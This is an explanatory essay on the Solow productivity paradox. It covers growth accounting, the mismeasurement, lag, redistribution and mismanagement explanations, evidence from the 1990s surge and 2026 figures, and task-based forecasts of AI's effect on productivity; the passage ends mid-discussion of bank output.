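# The Solow productivity paradox: how to tell whether computers and AI raise output or only intensify competition

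## What Solow said, and what would count as an answer

The Solow productivity paradox is the observation that computers spread through the American economy in the 1970s and 1980s while productivity, the amount people produce from a given amount of work and equipment, grew more slowly than before. It is named after Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote in the New York Times Book Review of 12 July 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Writers on artificial intelligence have since reused the sentence; the newsletter Faster, Please!, in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, replaced computers with AI. Both versions raise the question of whether society ends up with more when firms automate office work, or whether the firms use the gain to compete with one another.

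The sentence was an aside in *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow's (1987) review of *Manufacturing Matters* by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who directed a research group on the international economy at Berkeley. Bhagwati (1989), in a review also titled *Manufacturing Matters*, described the book as an attempt to startle a complacent nation into defending its industries. Solow agreed with much of it, including the claim that the United States could never pay for its imports of manufactured goods by selling services abroad. But he faulted Cohen and Zysman for "one cop-out". They believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing and that American industry had failed to take advantage. Yet they wrote that they did not need to show a break in the trend of productivity growth, since any break would depend on how effectively firms used the technology. Just before the famous line,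 Solow answered that they were embarrassed, like everyone else, because what people felt to be a technological revolution had coincided with a slowdown in productivity growth everywhere, including Japan.

Solow's complaint was that people who announce a revolution in production should explain why the production figures do not show it. In the review, he did not blame computers for the slowdown or call them useless to the firms that bought them. "It depends how well firms use them" may be true, but it becomes an explanation only once someone specifies what good use looks like and when its effects should appear.

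The economic historian David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, called Solow's remark "offhand" and recalled that economists "almost overnight" came to treat it as the leading puzzle of the late twentieth century. By the end of 1988 the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity had printed 85 pages by Baily, Gordon and colleagues (1988), *The Productivity Slowdown, Measurement Issues, and the Explosion of Computer Power*, whose title, like Solow's sentence, pairs computers with productivity. A decade later Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, argued that the line resonated because people also hoped computers would reverse the slowdown that began around 1973, when growth in American output per hour fell from 2.9 per cent a year to 1.1 per cent. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, objected to linking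 the two, saying the slowdown was a problem "but not a computer problem". If he was right, computers could have made the country richer while something else slowed productivity growth.

In *Interview with Robert Solow* (Clement 2002), Solow said that the faster growth of 1995 to 2000 had removed part of the paradox, but that he still did not think economists fully understood the rest. He suggested that businesses might have needed time to learn, or might have wasted a lot of computing power early on.

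### The terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A workshop that makes 1,000 chairs in 2,000 hours has a labour productivity of half a chair an hour.

Total factor productivity, or multifactor productivity, is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If the workshop buys a second saw and its output rises by just what an extra saw should add, labour productivity rises but total factor productivity does not change. If the workers rearrange their benches and make more chairs with the same tools in the same hours, both rise. Economists calculate total factor productivity as a remainder, through a procedure called growth accounting. The remainder is called the "Solow residual" because Solow did the founding work on it in the 1950s. It is an imperfect measure of technology because, as Reed College's *Case of the Day* explains, it can also rise when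 production grows in scale or when redundant farm workers move to more useful jobs in the city.

Solow did not specify in his 1987 review which of these measures he meant. Triplett thinks it must have been total factor productivity. The choice matters because a computer that takes over clerks' work at a cost equal to its contribution raises output per hour but not total factor productivity.

IT capital is the stock of computers, software and communications equipment that firms use in production. A bank's IT capital, for example, includes its mainframe, its account software and the lines to its branches. Definitions vary. *The Productivity of Information Technology* (Brynjolfsson, 1991) notes that a common American definition covers little besides computers, while others add photocopiers, instruments and services.

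A real gain is more or better output for society from the same resources, whoever receives it. A transfer is a gain to one party matched by another party's loss. In economics, rent is income above what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. A surgeon who earns $300,000 a year but would go on operating for $200,000 receives a rent of $100,000. Rent-seeking means spending resources to capture existing wealth instead of creating more, as when a taxi company pays lobbyists to stop the city issuing new licences. Information is well suited to capturing wealth in this way. Brynjolfsson cites a 1971 argument by the economist Jack Hirshleifer that early knowledge of the weather, or of anything else that moves prices, can be very profitable to its owner even if total output does not rise. For example, a trader who hears of a frost a day early can buy coffee cheaply from people who have not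 heard, but the trade does not increase the amount of coffee.

In an arms race, rivals commit more resources in response to one another, and their efforts largely cancel out. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) gives the example of trees in a forest. Each tree grows taller to escape its neighbours' shade, until all of them are tall and collect about as much sunlight as before, but have put far more wood into their trunks.

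The Red Queen effect is the need to keep improving just to hold one's position, because rivals improve too. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice and the Red Queen run until Alice is out of breath and find themselves under the tree where they started. The biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the scene in 1973 to explain why, in the fossil record, a group's chance of extinction stayed roughly constant however long it had already survived, as Solé recounts in *Revisiting Van Valen's Red Queen Hypothesis*. Van Valen argued that a species adapts largely to other species, which are adapting too. Prey become faster and predators develop sharper sight, so neither gains a lasting advantage.

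Management researchers later applied the idea to firms. *The Red Queen effect* (Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues, 2008) examined more than 4,700 competitive moves, such as price cuts and product launches, across 11 industries. A firm's moves raised its own performance, but they also made its rivals move more often and sooner, which worked against it. This can be an arms race, but an industry can also improve while its firms keep the same relative positions. The Smith School of Business at the University of Maryland, where two of the researchers taught, gives American airlines as an example. Southwest forced its competitors to become more like it, some went out of business, and the industry became more efficient. Economists disagree about how much competition is wasteful. *More on Allegedly Wasteful Competition* (2014), a post on the blog Cafe Hayek, disagrees with the economist Steve Landsburg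 on this point.

### Four explanations

The standard list of explanations for the paradox comes from a survey of the research by Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*. It has four entries:

- Mismeasurement: computers do yield gains, but the statistics miss them, because much of the benefit takes the form of quality, variety, speed and convenience.
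- Lags: the gains are real but come years after the spending, once people and organisations have learned to use the machines.
- Redistribution: computers help the firms that buy them at the expense of other firms, so total output does not grow.
- Mismanagement: computers do not pay even for the firms that buy them, and managers go on buying because they judge badly or serve their own interests.

Mismeasurement and lags are the hopeful explanations, since they imply that the benefits exist or are on the way. Redistribution and mismanagement imply that there are no large benefits to find. Brynjolfsson warned that "a shortfall of evidence is not necessarily evidence of a shortfall", and he suspected that measurement problems accounted for most of the gap.

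He pointed out that redistribution would cause no shortfall in the firms that buy computers. Companies that spend heavily on computers would take sales and profits from those that do not, and their returns would look fine. So evidence that computers pay off for their buyers counts against mismanagement but not against redistribution. It is therefore odd that later lists often left redistribution out. Triplett reviewed seven positions on the paradox and David sorted the debate into three, and neither included it.

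### Two firms, three outcomes

An invented example helps distinguish the possibilities. Two workshops in a town each sell 1,000 chairs a year at $100. Each chair takes two hours of work at $40 an hour. Ignoring materials, there are no other costs, so each workshop makes a profit of $20,000 a year. The town buys 2,000 chairs a year whatever happens. Each workshop then starts paying $5,000 a year for computers.

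Suppose the computers guide the saws and save half an hour a chair. Each workshop saves $20,000 in wages, or $15,000 after paying for the computers. If neither workshop cuts its price, the owners keep the $15,000 each. If they compete on price until a chair costs $85, the customers get all of it. Now suppose instead that the computers save no time, and each workshop uses them to find and win over the other's customers. Sales end up where they began, and each owner is $5,000 poorer.

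| | Before | Costs fall, owners keep the gain | Costs fall, customers get it | Costs do not fall, firms fight over sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a chair | $100 | $100 | $85 | $100 |
| Hours worked, per firm | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Profit, per firm | $20,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Chairs per hour worked | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Customers' saving, whole town | – | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |
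| Net gain to owners and customers | – | $30,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |

The $30,000 is a real gain only if the workers whose hours the saws replace find other work worth as much. If they sit idle, part of the $30,000 is a transfer from them. Real industries also combine outcomes from different columns. A gain that owners keep in one year may reach customers a few years later, when a rival catches up.

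In the last column's fight for customers, each workshop has good reason to buy computers, even though the two together waste $10,000 a year. If only one buys them, it wins 400 customers from the other. It then sells 1,400 chairs at a margin of $20, pays $5,000 for its computers and makes $23,000, while its rival sells 600 chairs and makes $12,000. The rival does better to buy computers too, which raises its profit to $15,000. After that, neither can stop alone without dropping to $12,000.

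When only one workshop has bought computers, three ways of judging the purchase give three different answers. The buyer's profit has risen by $3,000. The town's labour productivity has not changed, because it still takes 4,000 hours to make 2,000 chairs. Social welfare, defined here as everyone's benefits less the resources used up, has fallen by $5,000, the cost of the computers. A researcher who compared the two firms would find the buyer earning $11,000 more than the other, and might well report an excellent return on IT.

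Accounts can also mislead in the opposite direction. If customers get the gain, profit is $20,000 both before and after the computers, and an owner who looked only at profit would conclude that the money was wasted. The national figures do capture the gain, since output per hour rises by a third. But because statisticians value output at constant prices, productivity rises by the same third whether owners or customers benefit, so this figure alone doesn't show who gained.

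Suppose instead that the computers save no time and win no customers, but let each workshop shape a chair to its buyer's back. Hours, prices and sales do not change, and profits fall to $15,000. Every figure that an accountant or a statistician would normally record matches the last column of the table. Yet if buyers value the fit at $20 a chair, they gain $40,000 of consumer surplus, the value they get from a product beyond the price they pay, and the town is $30,000 better off after paying for the machines. Brynjolfsson gave two practical examples of this problem. A clothing maker that offers more colours and sizes of shirt will typically look less productive than one that makes a single kind, and cash machines can lower banks' measured productivity if they lead customers to write fewer cheques.

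### The order of the tests

The national productivity figures come first because they were Solow's subject. They can show whether productivity across a whole economy sped up, and when, but they are much weaker evidence of the cause, because many things besides computers affect them. If they show no speedup, the gains may have gone unmeasured or may not have arrived yet, so the next step is to check for both. This can uncover gains the statistics missed, but it can also excuse any disappointing technology indefinitely unless those who claim a delay name a date or a sign to watch for.

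Firms differ in how many computers they buy, so their records allow a more precise estimate of what computers add. These records can show whether computers are profitable for the firms that buy them, which bears directly on mismanagement. But as the two workshops illustrate, the records cannot separate new output from sales taken from rivals. Tracking prices, wages and profits then helps to show who keeps a gain. High profit alone does not show that output has risen, since a firm that has taken its rival's customers is also more profitable.

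Some savings never lower prices or raise profits because the firm absorbs them as overhead, the administrative and support work that does not itself produce what the firm sells. Staff numbers and budgets can show where that work is, but they cannot prove it useless. In Brynjolfsson's example, scheduling software lets a firm replace two truckers with one clerk, which raises productivity even though the office staff grows.

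The test for an arms race comes last because it draws on all the others. It involves checking whether rivals spend more in response to one another's spending and whether anyone outside the contest benefits. A good answer settles the question for one market, such as high-speed financial trading, where researchers have tried to estimate the waste. Every other market needs its own evidence, including hiring, medical billing and the courts, where both sides now use AI.

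## Reading the national productivity figures

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much computers contributed to a change in productivity, because the national figures for output and hours do not show this.

### How growth accounting works

Each input's contribution is its share of income multiplied by its rate of growth:

*output growth = (IT capital's share × its growth) + (other capital's share × its growth) + (labour's share × its growth) + growth of total factor productivity*

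In a hypothetical economy, output grows by 3 per cent in a year. IT capital earns 1 per cent of all income and grows by 20 per cent, so it adds 0.2 percentage points to that growth. Other capital earns 32 per cent of income and grows by 2.5 per cent, which adds 0.8 points. Labour earns the remaining 67 per cent, and hours grow by 1.5 per cent, which adds 1 point. These contributions total 2 points, and the remaining point is growth in total factor productivity. If IT capital earned 3 per cent of income, the same 20 per cent growth would add 0.6 points.

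Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives a breakdown of growth in labour productivity, or output per hour. In the example, output per hour grows by 1.5 per cent. One percentage point comes from total factor productivity and half a point from capital deepening, which is growth in equipment per hour worked. Published accounts usually add a term for labour quality, which rises when the workforce shifts towards more productive workers.

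Economists cannot directly observe how much output would rise if firms had a little more of an input, so they use income shares instead. This works if firms pay for each input roughly what it adds to output. For computers, even the income is an estimate. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, followed the method of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the American figures. They assumed that every kind of capital earns the same net return, about 4 per cent in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30 per cent of its value that year through depreciation and another 34 per cent because computer prices were falling. To cover these losses and earn the 4 per cent return, a dollar's worth of computer had to bring in 68 cents a year, so they used that figure as its income.

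Growth accounting therefore assumes that computers pay for themselves. Suppose the two workshops in the earlier example use their computers only to compete for customers. The computers cost $10,000 a year, which is 5 per cent of sales of $200,000. If both workshops increase their stock of computers by 20 per cent and still sell 2,000 chairs between them, an economist would record a contribution of 1 percentage point from IT capital and a fall of 1 point in total factor productivity. The waste would be included in total factor productivity, along with everything else that affects it. So a positive contribution from IT capital is not evidence against mismanagement or an arms race.

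### Why computers hardly showed in the 1980s

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, argued that people puzzled by Solow's remark had expected too much. The number of computers was growing quickly, but they were still a small part of the capital stock. Their contribution to output growth, calculated by multiplying their share by their growth rate, was therefore small. Oliner and Sichel's updated figures from 2000 illustrate this calculation.

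| United States, business outside farming | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware's share of income | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Growth of the hardware stock, per year | 31.4% | 17.5% | 36.0% |
| Hardware's contribution to output growth, points per year | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Contribution of all IT capital, points per year | 0.51 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Growth of output per hour, per year | 1.43% | 1.61% | 2.66% |
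| Growth of total factor productivity, per year | 0.40% | 0.57% | 1.25% |

Up to 1990, hardware grew by more than 30 per cent a year but added less than 0.3 points to growth. By Triplett's figures, productivity growth after 1973 was 1.8 points a year lower than before. If computers had contributed twice as much, the extra growth would have offset about a sixth of that drop. This largely explains why computers did not restore productivity growth, but not why it slowed. Oliner and Sichel did not try to explain the slowdown, and conceded that their framework attributes most of it to "a mysterious deceleration" in total factor productivity.

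The estimated contribution of computers also depends on disputed assumptions. Karl Whelan, a colleague of Oliner and Sichel at the Federal Reserve, assumed that a computer stays fully productive until its owner scraps it. This made his estimate of the computer stock about a third larger than theirs and raised hardware's contribution for 1996 to 1998 from their 0.58 percentage points a year to 0.82. Michael Kiley, another colleague, subtracted the cost of disruption when firms install new machines, and got a negative contribution of 0.27 points a year for 1985 to 1998. Oliner and Sichel thought this adjustment was too large because it implied that spending on training, support and upkeep would fall away once the investment boom ended, when mature computer systems also need a great deal of support.

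### The surge after 1995

In December 2000, *What's New About the New Economy?* (Bosworth and Triplett, 2000) described productivity growth as "soaring" after a quarter-century of near stagnation. *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) put total factor productivity growth at 0.34 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995 and 0.99 per cent a year from 1995 to 1998.

Two teams broke the speed-up into its sources and got almost the same results. Oliner and Sichel found that output per hour grew about 1 percentage point a year faster in 1996–99 than in 1991–95. More capital per hour, nearly all of it IT, accounted for 0.50 points of the difference, and faster growth of total factor productivity accounted for 0.69. Slower growth in labour quality subtracted 0.13. Jorgenson and Stiroh, using slightly different years and a broader measure of output, attributed 0.49 points to capital and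 0.63 to total factor productivity, less 0.12 for labour quality.

The capital part arose because computer prices fell faster, by 28 per cent a year from 1995 to 1998 against 15 per cent a year in the early 1990s, and firms bought more computers. The part due to total factor productivity is harder to interpret, because it could come from the firms that make computers or from the firms that use them. Oliner and Sichel used prices to separate the two. If chips get steadily cheaper while the inputs for making them do not, chipmakers must be getting more output from the same resources, or they would go out of business. By this method, the makers of computers and chips accounted for 0.37 of the 0.69 points and the rest of business for 0.32. Counting both the use of IT and the productivity gains in making computers and the chips inside them, Oliner and Sichel credited IT with about two-thirds of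 the speed-up in labour productivity.

Jorgenson and Stiroh drew a more cautious conclusion from similar numbers. They saw little evidence of spillovers, meaning gains to IT users beyond what they had paid for. Finance, insurance, real estate and other services had invested heavily in computers, yet their productivity growth lagged. Part of the lag might come from the difficulty of measuring what services produce.

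The sharpest objection came from Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. His paper *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000) argued that the boom itself caused part of the surge. When sales rise quickly, firms do not take on staff in proportion. Gordon estimated that hours rise by about three-quarters as much as output, so output per hour rises for a while even if nobody has found a better way of working. He attributed 0.54 points of the 2.82 per cent annual growth in output per hour from 1995 to 1999 to this effect. The remaining trend was 0.81 points faster than that of 1972 to 1995. By his estimate, changes in price measurement and labour quality explained a little of this acceleration. The other 0.62 points came from computers, about half from their wider use and half from better ways of making them and their chips, which left no gain from better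 business practice elsewhere.

Gordon then removed durable manufacturing, the 12 per cent of the economy that makes long-lasting goods such as computers. In the other 88 per cent, after the same adjustments, trend growth in output per hour had risen by only 0.05 percentage points. The extra computers should have added more than that, so trend growth in total factor productivity there had fallen. One of his explanations was that much investment in websites merely moved sales between firms, as when the bookshop chains Borders and Barnes & Noble tried to defend themselves against Amazon. Growth accounting cannot test that explanation, because total factor productivity growth would be just as low if the websites were useful but badly run.

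Even on this account the country was better off, because making a chip with fewer resources is a real gain. The dispute was over whether the firms that bought the chips gained more than a fair return on their money. It depended largely on the 0.32 points that Oliner and Sichel found in the rest of business. Gordon attributed such gains to the boom. Oliner and Sichel did not try to separate boom from trend, which they considered difficult in the middle of an expansion. They also pointed out that new data, including an October 1999 revision of the national accounts, had raised Gordon's earlier estimate of the trend's speed-up from 0.3 to 0.5 points. Computer-making could not account for that much, so his original claim that it explained the whole speed-up no longer held.

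Later evidence from separate industries supports the view that productivity also rose among the users of IT. Stiroh (2001), who had co-written the previous year's cautious paper, compared 1995–99 with 1987–95 and found that productivity growth had risen in eight of ten broad sectors, with sizeable gains in wholesale trade, retail trade and services. The two sectors that slowed, agriculture and mining, were very small. Stiroh measured labour productivity, and more equipment could explain those gains. Fernald and Ramnath (2004) looked at total factor productivity and found that most of its acceleration lay outside the production of IT, again with a substantial rise in wholesale and retail trade. The expansion ended with the recession of 2001, but output per hour grew by roughly 3 per cent a year through the late 1990s and early 2000s (Frey (2026), *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer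 Revolution*), which counts against the boom as the only explanation.

Trade is informative because a shop that merely takes customers from the shop next door does not raise the productivity of retailing as a whole. If overall productivity rises, either shops are using fewer resources to do the same work or customers are moving to shops that already do. Both are real gains, but the industry figures do not show that computers caused them, and the internet probably had little to do with them at first. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of American electronic commerce in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved a tenth of the resources. The saving came to $15 billion, or 0.2 per cent of business output. Spread over four years, that is much less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

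The surge faded after about 2004, which forecasters did not foresee. In a retrospective on the surge, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh noted that IT had mattered less since the dot-com crash of 2000, but still projected private productivity growth of about 2.4 per cent a year for the following decade. The Harvard economist Jason Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that he now expects AI to lift growth from 1.5 per cent (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). Splitting past growth into its sources did little to help predict how long it would last.

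### Factories that used computers

If computers made their users more productive, productivity should have grown faster in industries that invested heavily in them. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) tested this in 387 American manufacturing industries. It ranked the industries by the share of their investment that went to computers and tracked the price-adjusted value of shipments per worker from 1980 to 2009.

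Productivity grew faster in industries that invested heavily in computers, but almost all of the difference came from the industries that make computers. With computer makers included, an industry one standard deviation above the average in computer investment gained about 10 per cent a decade on the average industry. Without them, the lead of the heavy investors reached a few percentage points in the late 1990s, shrank after 2001 and was gone by 2009.

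Acemoglu and colleagues checked whether a different measure of technology use would change their result. The relationship weakened when they counted only recent computer investment. They then used 1988 and 1993 surveys of factories' use of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Output per worker did grow faster in the industries that used more of these technologies, but only until the late 1990s.

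"Return of the Solow Paradox?" also examines output and employment separately. From the 1990s, shipments from industries that used IT heavily fell relative to those from other industries, and their employment fell faster still. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the paradox is solved, because a firm that cuts its costs can lower its prices and sell more, so the heavy users of IT should have expanded. Output per worker can rise even in a shrinking industry. If output drops by 10 per cent and the workforce by 15 per cent, each remaining worker produces about 6 per cent more.

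Shipments fell in both quantity and money value, which neither weak demand nor mismeasured quality can easily explain. If customers had not wanted more of the goods even at lower prices, the quantity should have held steady. If statisticians had missed improvements in quality and so understated the quantity, the money value should have held up. The pattern also does not fit the idea that computers were steadily replacing workers, because the relative loss of jobs stopped around 2000.

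The study covers only manufacturing, whereas much of the surge elsewhere was in trade. It also compares industries with one another, so the effect of a technology that helped all of them equally would not appear, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge. Foreign competition or some other factor may also have hit the computer-using industries harder. The study does show that rising output per worker is poor evidence of a technological gain without checking whether output itself rose.

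### The figures in the age of AI

Output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The more widely reported figure, 3.6 per cent, is an annualised rate (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Productivity rose by about 0.9 per cent in three months, and would rise by 3.6 per cent in a year if that pace continued, which it seldom does. The first estimate for the second quarter was 1.4 per cent, as Newsroom America reported in August. In manufacturing the third-quarter rate was only 0.3 per cent.

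Early figures also change. Forecasters expected productivity to grow at an annualised 1.9 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, and the first estimate was 2.8 per cent, according to *US: Productivity and Costs*, a bulletin from the exchange operator CME Group. *Productivity Increased in Q4*, in the trade paper Used Car News, reported that a later release put the figure at 1.8 per cent. That was slightly below the forecast, so it would have been a mistake to credit AI with the unexpectedly high first estimate.

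Revisions can also raise the figures. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged. This raised measured productivity without any change in how offices or factories worked. After the revision and the addition of fourth-quarter data, average productivity growth over the current business cycle rose from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year.

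The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a productivity series that tries to remove the effect that concerned Gordon, which is that firms work people and machines harder in good times. Frey writes that productivity grew by just 0.2 per cent year on year by that measure. He contrasts this with the headline rate of 1.8 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, but that is one quarter's growth at an annual rate. Headline growth over the four quarters to the end of 2025 was 2.5 per cent, so the year-on-year gap is wider than his comparison suggests. The gap may not be entirely cyclical, however. The San Francisco series measures total factor productivity, so if his 0.2 per cent comes from it, the figure also excludes whatever workers gained from having more equipment.

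In a mid-2026 review of the evidence, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far. Growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI. They also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They still expect large and lasting effects on productivity, though the size and timing are uncertain. Their argument that the causes came before generative AI is good evidence about the start of the pickup, but weaker evidence about the latest quarters, when more firms were using better systems.

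Furman and Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, interpreted the figures in opposite ways when Feng interviewed them in July 2026. Furman calculated that labour productivity had grown by 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, and slightly faster recently. He thought AI had helped but was not necessarily the main cause. Mihov calculated total factor productivity for 2024 and 2025 and found that it had not driven the growth in labour productivity. Total factor productivity was falling in the 2026 figures, which he described as the same equipment and workers producing less.

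Furman and Mihov differ more in tone than in substance. More equipment alone could explain the growth that Furman measured, which would fit Mihov's finding. Furman, the more optimistic of the two, credits AI with perhaps half a percentage point of growth in total since 2019. That is about a thirtieth of the total, since growth of 2.1 per cent a year adds up to more than 14 per cent over that time. His best guess is that growth will rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent a year, well below the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

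### Building for AI, and the missing comparison

AI also affects the national figures in a way that has little to do with whether it is useful. Companies are rapidly building data centres, and national accountants count the production of new buildings and equipment as output. If a builder in the chair-making town puts up a $50,000 shed for the workshops' computers, the town's output rises by $50,000 this year, even if the computers never help to make a chair. Furman told Feng that AI still affected the American economy mainly as a source of demand. Carollo and colleagues report that this demand has raised the prices of data-centre inputs such as memory chips.

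Such a boom can lift measured productivity without any help from the finished data centres. It shifts work towards industries with high output per hour, and it keeps firms busy, which temporarily raises output per hour, as Gordon described. Imports limit the effect, since a chip made abroad is not American output. Once a data centre is running, growth accounting treats it as capital that earns the normal return, so if it earns less, total factor productivity falls. Low or negative figures like Mihov's are consistent with wasted spending, but also with spending that has not yet raised output, as the productivity J-curve suggests, and the totals do not show which explanation is right.

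A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe how the American economy would have grown without computers or AI. Productivity in the 1980s might have slowed even more, or it might have slowed less. Some economists whom Oliner and Sichel cite argue that IT adoption caused the slowdown of the 1970s because firms took so long to learn to use the technology, though others dispute this. We cannot settle this question with growth accounting, which shows that output and computers grew together but assigns computers a contribution by assumption. Comparing industries, as Acemoglu and colleagues did, partly solves the problem, but only for effects that differ from one industry to the next.

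### Forecasts from a single formula

Instead of waiting for the totals, some economists estimate AI's effect from the tasks it could take over. Daron Acemoglu and the pair Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel did this in separate papers in 2024. They used the same formula, and their answers differ by a factor of ten. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets their inputs side by side, with three scenarios that Anton Korinek and colleagues published in 2026. The gain in total factor productivity is the product of four numbers:

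*gain = share of GDP in tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share of the value*

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues: modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
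| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30* | 0.45* | 0.80* |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
| Gain per year, points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

*\* On a logarithmic scale: 0.30 means that costs fall by about 26 per cent, and 0.80 by about 55 per cent. The totals for these scenarios come from a fuller model and differ slightly from the product of the four inputs.*

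Acemoglu's forecast is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 per cent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI can affect three times as much of the economy, that about twice as large a share of that is worth automating, and that each automated task saves one and a half times as much. These differences multiply, so the forecasts differ by much more than any single input does. If Acemoglu used their figure of 60 per cent for exposed tasks and kept his other inputs, his forecast would rise to about 2 per cent.

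Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that since 2024 new models have completed ever longer software tasks and the cost of running a model of a given ability has kept falling. Both trends favour the larger figures in the first and third rows. But firms still use AI so little that the figure in the second row, which depends on what they find profitable, could stay low for years. Frey also gives a reason to lower the estimated savings. Where someone is answerable for the result, as in law or medicine, a person has to check what the AI has written, which reduces the time saved.

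None of the formula's four inputs covers new products or faster research, and Carollo and colleagues believe that AI is already speeding up research, so all the forecasts could be too low. They could also be too high, because the formula counts savings that firms may use up in competing with each other. For example, if AI makes writing advertisements a quarter cheaper, the formula counts a gain based on that task's share of GDP. But if every firm responds by advertising more, the extra advertising may use up the saving.

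National figures will not settle every disagreement among these forecasters. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year is about a third of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 revision to its estimate for the business cycle, so even if he is exactly right, the effect would not be visible in the totals. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points is about as large as the whole rise in total factor productivity growth in the late 1990s, and would be hard to miss if it lasted several years. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios end in 2030. By then, AI would have raised total factor productivity by less than 1 per cent in the modest case and more than 13 per cent in the extreme one, a difference too large to be obscured by a revision or a boom.

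## Checking for unmeasured output and delayed gains

Mismeasurement and delay are the two explanations for the paradox that are consistent with computers raising output, and both can be true. Anyone who claims that output is missing from the statistics should be able to estimate how much is missing and since when.

### Pricing a better computer

Statisticians estimate real output by dividing buyers' spending by a price index. If a manufacturer sells 100 computers at $1,000 each both this year and last, its real output has risen only if this year's computers are better. Statisticians can estimate that improvement with a hedonic price index. They collect the prices and features of many models, estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, and adjust the price for the features that have changed.

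Say last year's computer had a speed rating of 100 and 8 gigabytes of memory, while this year's has a rating of 150 and 16 gigabytes. Last year's prices show that each extra point of speed cost buyers $4 and each extra gigabyte $25. The improvements would have cost $200 for speed and $200 for memory, so a machine as good as the new one would have sold for $1,400 last year. The new one sells for $1,000, which is a price cut of 29 per cent. The manufacturer still takes in $100,000, but its real output has risen by 40 per cent.

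Some economists suspected that these indexes fell too fast and so exaggerated the growth of computing, but Triplett rejected their objections. Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, distrusted the indexes because such steep price falls had no precedent. Researchers later found similar falls in France, in medical scanners and in early twentieth-century cars, and official statistics had missed most of them. Other critics pointed out that people use only a small part of a new computer's capacity. Triplett replied that the buyer has paid for that capacity whether or not an older machine would have been enough. This answers the objection about prices, but idle capacity still matters for productivity because it counts as capital and adds nothing to output.

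Paul McCarthy, writing for a conference of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, thought that a price index based on computer hardware alone must fall too fast, because computers come with software, which gets cheaper more slowly than hardware. Triplett showed that such an index falls too slowly. If the new machine in the example also comes with $100 worth of better software, its price should be compared with $1,500, which makes the fall 33 per cent instead of 29.

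Later research suggests that the official index fell too slowly. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) report that the American index for personal computers after 2010 tracked their average selling price almost exactly. If that index was right, personal computers did not improve at all for about five years. The official index for storage equipment fell by 12 per cent a year from 1993 to 2014, while the price of a gigabyte on a hard disk fell by 35 per cent a year.

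### What does a bank produce?

Griliches observed that more than 70 per cent of private American investment in computers went to trade, finance, insurance, property and other services. In several of these industries it is hard to say what the product is, let alone whether it has improved.

Banks charge nothing for many of their services, so statisticians often have no price to record. For example, in research that Triplett cites, a withdrawal from a cash machine cost a bank about half as much as one from a human teller, but the bank saved almost nothing because customers made about twice as many withdrawals to take out the same amount of money. Any gain from the machines was in convenience for customers, and because they seldom paid for it, a statistician would have to estimate its value separately. That value has limits, however. One large bank quickly lost many customers after it pushed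 them towards machines.

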